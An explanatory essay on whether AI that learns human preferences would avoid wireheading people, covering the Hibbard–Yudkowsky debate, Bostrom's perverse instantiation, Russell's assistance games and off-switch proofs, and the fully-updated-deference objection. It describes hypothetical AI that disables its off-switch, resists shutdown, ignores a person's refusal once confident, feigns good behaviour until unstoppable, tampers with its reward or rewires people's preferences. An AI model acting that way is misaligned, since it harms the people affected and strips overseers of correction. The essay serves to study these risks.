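# Whether AI that learns human preferences would avoid wireheading the people it serves

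## What is the happiness-maximizer failure, and how is preference learning meant to avoid it?

Wireheading a person means producing pleasure or satisfaction by acting directly on their brain instead of through the things they would otherwise seek. The idea entered AI safety through a thought experiment about a happiness maximizer, a very capable AI whose one fixed goal is to make measured human happiness as great as possible. It might cure diseases and end poverty, but it might also find that electrodes or drugs raise the measure further and more easily than any cure could, and use those.

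Preference learning is a family of designs that might avoid this. Engineers build an AI that infers what people want from their behaviour, statements or ratings and then acts on the inference, rather than writing down a goal such as happiness. If people do not want electrodes in their heads, an AI that has learned what they want should have no reason to put them there.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

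The best-known early proposal for a machine that values human happiness came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he argued against controlling such machines with laws like Isaac Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all love for every human being. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their source of reinforcement, the signal that makes a learning system repeat some behaviours and drop others. Hibbard himself saw that a machine that maximized average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother's love, which values each child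 separately.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, raised several objections to Hibbard's proposal. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) questioned its goal, asking what would happen if someone had goals beyond happiness, and how the design would recover if its programmers had made a philosophical mistake. His most famous objection used an example from his *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which an AI learns to make humans smile and ends by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He applied the example to Hibbard's proposal in a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that the story contradicts itself, since the AI must be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a drawing from a human face.

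Hibbard was right that a capable system could tell the two apart. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in an e-mail to Hibbard that this does not help, because the code that defines the goal is part of the AI, and the AI does not review that code and send it back if the result looks foolish. Tiling the galaxy with smileys looks stupid only by comparison with what the programmers intended. An early, weak system cannot make molecular smileys, so it never learns through correction that they do not count.

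Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) treats this as a problem of learning from examples. In a training set where a few smiles are labeled "positive" and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car are labeled "negative", two rules can fit the labels perfectly even though one includes molecular smileys and the other excludes them. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting them into smiles and everything else. Which rule the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. The examples therefore don't exclude the bad rule, but the argument gives little indication of how likely any particular learner is to adopt it.

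In the same essay, Yudkowsky then supposes that Hibbard has a smile detector that agrees with him about every human face. Yudkowsky thought this would still end badly, because a powerful enough AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The AI would be recognizing smiles correctly, so the fault would lie in its goal.

The version with pleasure centres came from Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list. Hibbard had offered a more careful design, in which the AI recognizes emotions as well as any human, keeps relearning how to do so, counts the dead as maximally unhappy, gives unhappiness extra weight and models what makes each person happy in the long run. Powell objected that the AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that the proper target was "long-term life satisfaction", which people recognize in those who have love,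 meaningful work and good conversation, but not in someone whose brain is permanently stimulated. He asked why an AI with a human-level understanding of happiness would do something that Powell could see people would not want. Powell's answer, which is close to the argument for preference learning, was that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI was instructed only to make them happy.

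Six years later Hibbard conceded a different error from the one Yudkowsky had alleged. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the AI would do best by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. This problem is broader than the smiley-face one, because even a richer description of the good life, with love and work in it, gives no protection if the AI can alter people to fit it.

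### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most widely read account of the failure in his book *Superintelligence*. He called it perverse instantiation, meaning that an AI achieves the goal as written but by means that the people who wrote it would reject. John Danaher summarises Bostrom's sequence of examples for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). An AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a grin. When the programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When it is told to make people happy, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centres.

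A better definition of happiness would be hard to write and might not prevent the failure. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) points out that no programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms. Paraphrasing it with other human concepts only postpones the difficulty, because the definition must end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider a definition from neuroscience, in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine maximizing pleasure in this sense could restructure human brains to put the maximum gloss on one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground.

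Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI may well know that people meant something else, but that its final goal is to make people happy, and the programmers' intentions are not part of that goal. It would use its knowledge of those intentions only as a means, for instance to appear well behaved until nobody can stop it. Danaher reports Richard Loosemore's objection that this worry assumes one style of AI design, which developers need not follow. The objection seems fair, and preference learning can be read as acting on it. If the problem is that the AI's knowledge of what people want doesn't affect its goal, developers can try to define the goal in terms of what people want.

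### Wireheading a person and tampering with a reward

"Wireheading" has a second meaning in the field, which is easy to confuse with the first. The word comes from experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, researchers mostly use it for an AI that gains access to its own reward signal and sets it to the maximum. "Reward tampering" is an overlapping term. Such an AI might stop doing anything useful, and a powerful one might also act to prevent anyone from taking the signal away.

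An AI can wirehead people without tampering with its own reward. A happiness maximizer that fits everyone with electrodes is pursuing exactly the goal it has. So a design that stops an AI from tampering with its own reward does not by itself protect the people it serves from wireheading.

The two problems overlap when human reactions supply the reward. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI whose reward comes from a button that its users press when it pleases them. Such an AI could seize the button, or it could change the users so that they never stop pressing it, which would make their brains part of the reward mechanism.

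### What "hedonism" can mean

Whether wireheading would be a mistake depends on what one thinks of pleasure, and "hedonism" can refer to several claims about it. Psychological hedonism is the claim that people are motivated only by pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Hedonism about well-being is the claim that only pleasure is good for a person, whatever that person wants. A third claim, about design, is that an AI ought to maximize pleasure.

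What people want, what benefits them, and what an AI should maximize can all differ. If hedonism about well-being is true, someone who pursues knowledge or fame for its own sake still benefits only from the pleasure it brings. Someone who accepts that pleasure is the only good might still refuse to let an AI maximize it, because they think the measure of pleasure could be wrong or that people are entitled to choose for themselves.

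Critics of the happiness maximizer mostly offer evidence about what motivates people. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky says he values freedom and cares whether people reached a state by their own efforts, even if they could never detect the difference. Muehlhauser and Helm observe that people commonly recoil from worlds filled with pleasure, such as the one in Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, and take this as a sign that pleasure is not all that people value. A hedonist about well-being can accept both points and reply that people are wrong about what is good for them.

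A preference learner has to form a view about what motivates people, even though it need not adopt a theory of well-being and nobody programs it to maximize pleasure. One view it will consider is the hedonism hypothesis, that pleasure is the only thing people want for its own sake. If it came to believe this, it might behave much like a happiness maximizer.

### From a fixed goal to a learned one

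By 2012 Yudkowsky and Hibbard, who had long disagreed, both favoured some kind of learning. Yudkowsky recommended in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that an AI learn human values in detail. Hibbard was more optimistic in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). He said that people are good at learning what those close to them value, and he thought it reasonable to expect machines much more intelligent than people to be better at it.

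But Hibbard's 2001 machine also learned, so learning alone can't make the difference. It learned what happiness looks like, but its programmers had already set happiness as the goal. In preference learning, the AI has to learn the goal itself. A preference here means a person's ranking of possible futures, and the person's choices, remarks and smiles are evidence of that ranking. An AI with this goal gains nothing by manufacturing smiles, because a smile it has wired into place is no evidence that the person wanted it there. Similarly, a doctor who wants a patient to recover gains nothing by dipping the thermometer in cold water, because the reading matters only as a sign of the fever.

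Preference learning has three main forms. One is inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000. It infers a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state of the world or to each history, from a person's behaviour, on the assumption that the person is pursuing it. If a woman walks past a nearby café every morning to reach one further away, the learner concludes that the further café scores higher for her, by enough to outweigh the extra walk. An estimate based on observation thus replaces the fixed goal. The method doesn't specify what the AI should do with the estimate, and an AI that simply maximizes its best guess has a fixed goal again.

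An assistance game addresses that gap. It is a game, in the mathematical sense, in which a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows. The AI's goal is to score well on that function, so it has to learn what the function is while it helps. Such an AI can have a reason to ask before it does anything drastic, since asking takes little time and its guess about what the human wants might be wrong.

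Companies have used a form of preference learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn text-predicting language models into chat assistants. People rate or compare the system's outputs. Developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, then train the AI to score well on the predictions. The predicted ratings replace the fixed goal. RLHF closely resembles Hibbard's first design. In both, a simpler system learns to recognize a human reaction, and a more capable one then maximizes what the simpler system recognizes. Developers can collect new ratings and retrain the reward model, much as Hibbard later wanted his machines to keep relearning.

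### How a learned goal could still lead to wireheading

To infer preferences from behaviour, a learner needs a human model, which is an assumption about how preferences, errors and weak self-control produce behaviour. If the model assumes that every choice reflects what the person wants, a man who gambles away his wages each month appears to prefer gambling to paying the rent. Enough behaviour of this kind could lead the AI to infer wrongly that the hedonism hypothesis is true, and to wirehead people as a result.

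A learner could also be right about every choice it has seen and still be wrong about a new one. In ordinary life, pleasure comes with friends, food and finished work, so "she wants friends" and "she wants the pleasure that friends bring" predict much the same behaviour. The predictions differ only when someone offers the pleasure without the friends. *Magical Categories* describes the same problem with photographs as the training examples. Here, the examples include no safe, permanent electrode, so how the learner extrapolates to one depends on its own biases.

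An AI that correctly learns what people currently want may still gain by changing what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm consider a machine that maximizes the satisfaction of human desires. People's desires are incoherent, and one person's often conflict with another's, so building a utopia to suit them all would take a lot of resources and perhaps be impossible. The machine would score better by rewiring everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. This is preference manipulation, which means changing what people want, by means they would not endorse, because the new wants score better. It is also the error that Hibbard admitted in 2012. To rule it out, the objective has to specify whether the AI serves the preferences people have now or the ones they would have after it changed them.

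Finally, the learned objective may reward only approval. In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that human agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then mass-produce whatever its classifier took for programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" RLHF could fail in a less exotic way. Someone whose brain is being stimulated by an electrode might sincerely give the top rating, and an AI that learns only to predict ratings would have no basis for scoring the stimulation lower.

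## Why would uncertainty about human preferences keep an AI from wireheading people?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the fullest case that an AI that learns people's preferences would not wirehead them. He argues that an AI that serves people's preferences but is uncertain what they are does better by asking than by acting on a guess. He and his colleagues have proved this for a simple version of the situation.

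### Russell's three principles

In Russell's view, the field went wrong by adopting a "standard model", in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and judge the machine by how well it achieves it. A happiness maximizer fits this model exactly. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, proposes to replace the model with three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

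1. The machine has one objective, which is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) uses "preferences" in a technical sense, to mean preferences "among lotteries over complete futures". A complete future is a whole course of events, and a lottery assigns a probability to each of several such futures. Someone with such preferences could in principle say whether she would choose a guaranteed ordinary life over an even chance of a much better or a much worse one. These preferences can concern more than how her life feels to her. A mother may prefer a future in which her children are safe to one in which an implant makes her feel sure that they are, and an AI built on the first principle has to take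 that preference into account.

Russell also defines "behaviour" broadly, to include inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he adds books. A machine could build a general picture of people from novels and then refine it for each person it meets. Many people have written that they would refuse a life of artificial bliss, so a machine that had read their writing would have evidence against wireheading people before it met anyone.

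In a passage from his book that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that machines should predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as highly uncertain. He does not want anyone to install a theory of the good life in machines, hedonist or otherwise. A machine could in principle keep a separate model for every person on Earth.

### The assistance game

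The mathematical version of the idea is older than the book. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the assistance game its formal definition, under an earlier name. The game consists of:

- a set S of states of the world;
- two sets of actions, A_H for the human and A_R for the AI (R for "robot");
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and what the two players do;
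- a set Θ of possible values for a parameter θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players share;
- a prior P₀(s, θ), which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ before play begins;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. The parameter θ stands for whatever distinguishes one person's preferences from another's. In the simplest case relevant to wireheading, it has two values, "wants only pleasure" and "wants other things as well". Only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the AI both see the state and choose an action.

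The AI learns about the human's preferences, θ, by Bayes's rule. After it sees the human take action a in state s, its new probability for each θ is proportional to P(a | s, θ) × P(θ). P(a | s, θ) comes from the AI's model of the human and is the probability that a person with preferences θ would take action a in state s. P(θ) is the probability the AI gave θ before it saw the action.

Suppose an AI starts with a probability of 0.75 that Maria wants only pleasure. She then gives up a concert to sit with a sick friend. Under the AI's model of human behavior, the chance of her doing this is 0.2 if she wants only pleasure and 0.4 if she wants other things too. Since 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, the probability that she wants only pleasure falls to 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the AI needs only this updated belief and the current state to act as well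 as possible, so it doesn't have to remember the concert.

In an assistance game, a robot helping a man who likes coffee in the morning would try to get it for him. If the robot instead learned his reward function by inverse reinforcement learning and adopted it as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

The human also knows that the AI is learning, and can teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a person can make two items of office supplies, after which a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A woman who values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48 would make two paperclips if she were working alone. A robot that saw this, and knew only that she preferred paperclips, would probably make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each,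 worth 50. Teaching matters for wireheading because a person can tell the AI that she does not want an electrode, rather than relying on it to infer this from her everyday behavior.

### What asking is worth

The proof in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) concerns a single decision. An AI is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human cannot write down her preferences, so the AI has only a probability distribution over U, which may be positive or negative. The AI has three options. It can act without consulting her, which is worth the average value, E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action to her and wait, leaving her free to switch it off.

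If she answers correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is then worth U in the first case and 0 in the second, which is max(U, 0), so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So asking is never worse than acting or doing nothing, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks U could be positive or negative. This is a case of the decision theory result that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

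Suppose the AI could give Maria a pleasure implant, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants only pleasure. The implant is worth +10 to her if she does and −20 if she does not.

| | Wants only pleasure (0.6) | Wants other things too (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Giving Maria the implant without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she refuses in exactly the cases where the implant would have hurt her. The AI therefore asks, even though it assigns a 60% probability to her wanting only pleasure. The theory protects people from implants they do not want, but if Maria really wants only pleasure, she will say yes and the AI will go ahead.

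A happiness maximizer in the same position would count the implant as +10 for Maria whatever she thinks of it. If it expected her to refuse with probability 0.4, asking her would have an expected value of 6, while acting without asking would have a value of 10. It would therefore have a reason to avoid asking and to disable any switch she might press. Unlike the preference learner, it would learn nothing about its objective from her refusal.

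Uncertainty alone would not protect her. If the probability that she wants only pleasure rises to 0.7, implanting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. An AI that had no way to ask would operate, despite a 30 per cent chance of doing her great harm. Russell makes the general point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine that can never learn more about its objective can replace the possible objectives with their average and then behave as if that were a fixed goal. The prospect of further evidence changes its behaviour. At 0.7, asking is worth 7, compared with 1 for implanting without asking.

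Her answer must also depend on what she wants. If the switch went off at random, the value of asking would be a weighted average of the values of acting and doing nothing, so it could never exceed the higher of the two.

Other researchers have since generalized the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the AI will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that its choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the AI a signal of her preferences, and a machine-learning model uses it to estimate their strength. The paper again proves that the AI never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. In the original game and both later versions, the protection can fail when the AI is nearly certain or people answer badly, as the next section explains.

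The original game leaves out the time people spend answering questions. An AI that accounted for this time should ask only when the expected gain outweighs it. This seems to help the proponents' case. Asking about the implant gains 6 points over the next best option, while asking which of two similar mugs someone prefers might gain a hundredth of a point, so a sensible assistant would ask about the implant and choose the mug itself. But designers cannot get unlimited safety by making an AI as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI with no idea what people want cannot identify anything worth proposing.

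### Options that cannot be undone

The case for asking is stronger when an action is irreversible. Suppose the implant's +10 or −20 builds up evenly over a hundred months, and a surgeon can remove the device harmlessly after the first month. The AI could then implant it, see how Maria responds, and have it removed if she objects. She gains the full 10 with probability 0.6 and loses a hundredth of 20, or 0.2, with probability 0.4. The trial's expected value is 6 − 0.08 = 5.92, almost as much as the 6 from asking beforehand. An AI that assigned even a small penalty to asking questions might skip this one.

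If nobody can remove the implant, a trial is the same as the full operation and is worth −2. Doing nothing is then the best alternative to asking, and the advantage of asking grows from 0.08 to 6.

Because the implant is irreversible, the AI also has a reason to wait. Suppose Maria is asleep and the probability that she wants only pleasure is 0.7. Implanting now is worth +1, while waiting until she can answer is worth 7, minus any loss from the delay. If the AI waits, it can still give her the implant tomorrow or leave her alone, depending on her answer.

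A pleasure implant is unusual because it may affect the judgment Maria would use to evaluate it. She might approve of it only because it was running. A surgeon might be able to remove it, but the AI would have learned little from the trial about what she wanted before. The AI may therefore need to ask about this kind of intervention beforehand.

### Leaving things as people have arranged them

An AI cannot ask about everything it might disturb. Russell says in *If We Succeed* that an uncertain AI will generally be "minimally invasive", helping people in ways that avoid changing features of the world whose value it does not know. He adds that even if it knew nothing about their preferences, it would take "empowering" actions that give them more options. Such an AI would have two reasons to avoid a permanent wireheading implant, which changes a great deal and closes off most of what a person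 might have done next.

He cites *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), for the minimally invasive behaviour. They start from the idea that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so its present state is evidence of what they want. If a room that Alice walks through every day contains an unbroken vase, she has presumably been stepping round it. Their algorithm calculates, for many possible reward functions, how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present condition, and favours those that make this likely. The robot then combines the result with its instructions.

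Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated rooms. Alice sent the robot to a purple door without mentioning the vase in the way, and the robot went around it. When the robot found two apples in a basket, it inferred that she wanted apples picked. It also learned to put a battery into a toy train, because one battery was already gone and the train was running. Two cruder methods penalized the robot for changing the room or for making some states unreachable. Both treated using up the battery as damage, so the robot used it only if Alice's instructions had mentioned the train and the penalty was small.

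In the last room, the vase stood well away from any route Alice would have taken. The robot knew where she had started, so it learned nothing from the intact vase and broke it on its way to the door. The cruder methods left the vase alone. The algorithm did better when it was unsure where she had started, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken the vase but hadn't.

The human brain may be more like the distant vase than the nearby one. Hardly anyone has had the chance to install a safe device for permanent bliss, so the absence of such devices is weak evidence that people do not want them. Shah and colleagues note that the algorithm would not infer that people care about oxygen in the atmosphere, because people did not put it there. The same gap may apply to people's pleasure centres, which they did not design.

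This supports Russell's claim less strongly than the off-switch theorem supports the claim about asking. The algorithm relied on hand-coded features and a complete model of how its simulated rooms worked, and it learned to avoid damage only where Alice could have caused that damage herself. A blanket rule against irreversible changes might protect people better from an implant, but it would also forbid some changes they want.

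### A comfortable, enfeebled humanity

People might also lose their independence without being wireheaded. Russell imagines a race of "lotus eaters" who grow weaker as machines take over running their civilization. E. M. Forster described such a world in *The Machine Stops* (1909), a story in which machines look after everyone and hardly anyone does anything useful.

Russell argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that the first principle already covers the risk of AI making people feeble or dependent. People do not want this in the long run, so a machine that serves their preferences will not do it. It would sometimes refuse to tie someone's shoelaces, as parents do when a child is old enough to learn. The same answer applies to wireheading. Someone might accept more comfort every day and still prefer a future in which she does things for herself to one of permanent comfort. Because preferences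 range over complete futures, the AI has to take account of that preference as well as her daily choices.

But the shoelace case requires more of the AI than the off-switch game does. In the off-switch game, the human says yes or no, and the AI does well to go along with her. In the shoelace case, someone asks for help with his laces, and the AI refuses because it believes he wants something else in the long run. It may well be right. But the more freely it overrides requests on these grounds, the more the outcome depends on how well it understands people's long-run preferences, rather than on their ability to stop it.

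Russell does not think good design is enough. People find exertion tiring, and he expects they may build machines that are a little more helpful, and a little less concerned with human vigour, than the machines themselves would choose to be. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and says they did it because civilization would otherwise have fallen apart. He thinks that once machines remove that need, people could quickly lose the habit of learning unless they find a culture that keeps it going. He also concedes that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, which a later section examines.

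### From theory to working systems

Assistance games are hard to solve because the AI must plan for everything it might come to believe about θ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human already knows θ to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also relaxed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. But researchers were still working with fewer than twenty possible goals.

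In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) raised the number of possible goals to more than 10^400. They built a simplified version of the video game Minecraft in which a player sees the plan of a house and an AI assistant has to infer it from what the player builds. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One neural network predicts both the plan and the player's next move, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to choose what to build.

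With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the player's actions from about 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3 per cent. Human participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. When it had built a wall too high and a player broke one or two of the surplus blocks, it removed the rest.

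To make learning easier, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried changing the shared reward so that the assistant was rewarded only for its own actions. They warned that even this small change could be dangerous, because it might give the assistant a reason to stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

These results show that an AI can infer a complicated goal from what someone does and accept correction about it. They are weaker evidence about wireheading, because the assistant could change only the blocks, not what the player wanted. The researchers could also train it on a collection of houses and check each block against the true plan, but nobody has a comparable collection of human lives with each person's true preferences recorded. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models by treating chat messages as actions and having a second model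 judge whether the user's task was done, but they leave this to future work.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) presents what it describes as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games played over many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only her action. Over enough rounds, the algorithms earn on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

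That guarantee does not cover the implant. The model's rounds are separate, so it has no irreversible actions that could spoil later rounds. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas in real life someone would have to measure it. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but their sequence is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove basic limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

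In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the two founding papers, called assistance games "first and foremost" a tool for analysis. He said that building them into the AI systems of the time would bring other benefits but would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because the available methods could not track the right kinds of uncertainty in systems powerful enough to be dangerous. AssistanceZero has since shown that an AI can track its uncertainty about an enormous number of possible houses, but an AI deciding about an implant would need to track its uncertainty about everything a person might want.

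## Does the protection last once the AI has learned a great deal?

According to the off-switch theorem, an AI does better by asking when it is unsure whether an action is good and the person answers correctly. An AI that has watched Maria for ten years should be much less unsure than on the first day, and Maria, like everyone else, sometimes gives bad answers.

### Confidence and wrong answers

Suppose that Maria answers the question about the implant wrongly with probability e, whatever she really wants. The implant is still worth +10 if she wants only pleasure and −20 if she does not. If the AI puts the probability that she wants only pleasure at 0.9, implanting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Asking and following her answer is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e, or 9 − 11e. The AI therefore stops asking once e passes 2/11, or about 0.18.

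| Probability that she wants only pleasure | Implant without asking | Ask first | Error rate above which the AI stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.002 |

The limit falls because Maria might refuse by mistake or because she wants other things, and the more confident the AI is that she wants only pleasure, the more likely it thinks a mistake is. At a probability of 0.9 that she wants only pleasure and an error rate of 0.2, the chance that she wants only pleasure and refuses by mistake is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The chance that she wants other things and refuses correctly is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. After hearing "no", the AI would still put the probability that she wants only pleasure at 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The implant would then be worth slightly more than nothing, so the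 AI would have a reason to ignore her refusal even if it did ask.

The e in these sums is the AI's estimate of Maria's error rate. If she never makes mistakes but the AI thinks she errs a fifth of the time, it will treat her as if she did. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, argue that people make more mistakes when they judge long and complicated plans, which would make an AI increasingly willing to disregard their judgments. A lifetime with an implant is a long plan, so this argument would apply to Maria's judgment of it. Any penalty for taking up Maria's time also matters more as the AI's confidence grows. At a confidence of 0.999, even a perfect answer improves the outcome by only 0.02, so a very small penalty would be enough to stop the AI from asking.

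The AI skips the question whether or not its confidence is justified, because its estimates are the same either way. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that each of a hundred people wants the implant, and people answer wrongly 5 per cent of the time. If it is right about 99 of them, implanting without asking gains 970 points, and asking first gains about 940. But if it is mistaken and all hundred want other things, implanting without asking loses 2,000 points, while asking first would have lost about 100.

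### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) call the general problem "fully updated deference". An AI that defers to people because it is uncertain does so only while it expects to learn something from them. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it does whatever is best according to its final beliefs, even if people object, because their objections no longer give it new information.

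In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Scott Alexander (2022) explains the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. People trying to shut it down point out that it is still unsure about the colour. The AI asks them, they say red, and it carries on with red paperclips. Its uncertainty gave it a reason to consult people only about colour. Similarly, an AI that had ruled out every hypothesis except hedonism might ask Maria which kind of stimulation she likes best, but never whether she wants an implant.

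The protection can end before the AI reaches certainty. In the exchange that Alexander published, Yudkowsky says that the AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts. He adds that it can foresee this point, and so has a reason to protect itself from shutdown beforehand. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves pointed to a related weakness. An AI with another source for the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide. For the AI that puts the probability of hedonism at 0.6, giving Maria the final say is worth 4.6 if she answers wrongly one time in ten. Reading her diaries and keeping the decision to itself is worth 6 if the diaries would settle the matter.

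Freedman and Gleave give an example in which an AI resists shutdown even though none of its beliefs are wrong. A game lasts a hundred rounds and has two possible actions, one worth −1 to the human and the other +1. The AI proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. In the original one-round game it would comply. Here it stays on, because it has learned only that the first action is bad and it has 99 rounds left to propose the second. An easy fix in this case is to let the human also say "wait". She can then reject one proposal without ending the game, and the AI can infer from an order to shut down that it has nothing good left to offer. This fix assumes that she chooses correctly between the two replies.

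One of Russell's replies concerns the option of refusing shutdown in order to keep observing. He treats "do nothing, keep observing" as an action like any other, which the AI should propose to the human unless it already knows what she will decide. He sees no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless, and if it isn't, the AI has a reason to ask. This reply works for an AI that is still uncertain, but not for one that is confident and wrong.

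His main reply is that the AI should never get into that position. The paperclip story requires an AI that gives zero probability to everything people actually want, and only a badly chosen prior would do that. He argues that if the prior excluded the exact truth but allowed something 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had. Yudkowsky answers that for any learning rule anyone can currently state, the AI's average estimate will be far from human values by the time it stops looking. Alexander concludes that the disagreement is over whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct.

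That seems right to me as a description of their dispute, but it leaves out a point on which Yudkowsky is hard to answer.

An AI that learns preferences has a rule for learning them, which includes its model of humans. Russell points out that finding such a rule is much easier than writing down human values, just as it is easier to write a square-root algorithm than to work out the root of a trillion-digit number in one's head. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that an AI with a faulty rule would not let anyone edit the rule, because from the AI's point of view the edited version would draw the wrong conclusions.

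### Errors in what the AI starts with

Ryan Carey had already shown how an error of this kind defeats a shutdown command, using a small game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). ("CIRL" is the earlier name for an assistance game.) A safe route always earns the human 1 point. A risky route earns her 2 points or loses her 50, with equal probability, and only she knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty AI then expects either 2 or 54 points from the risky route, both better than 1, so it takes that route whatever she tells it. She loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games. Averaged over all games, these losses come to 2.5 points per game, which is more than she can earn from the rest.

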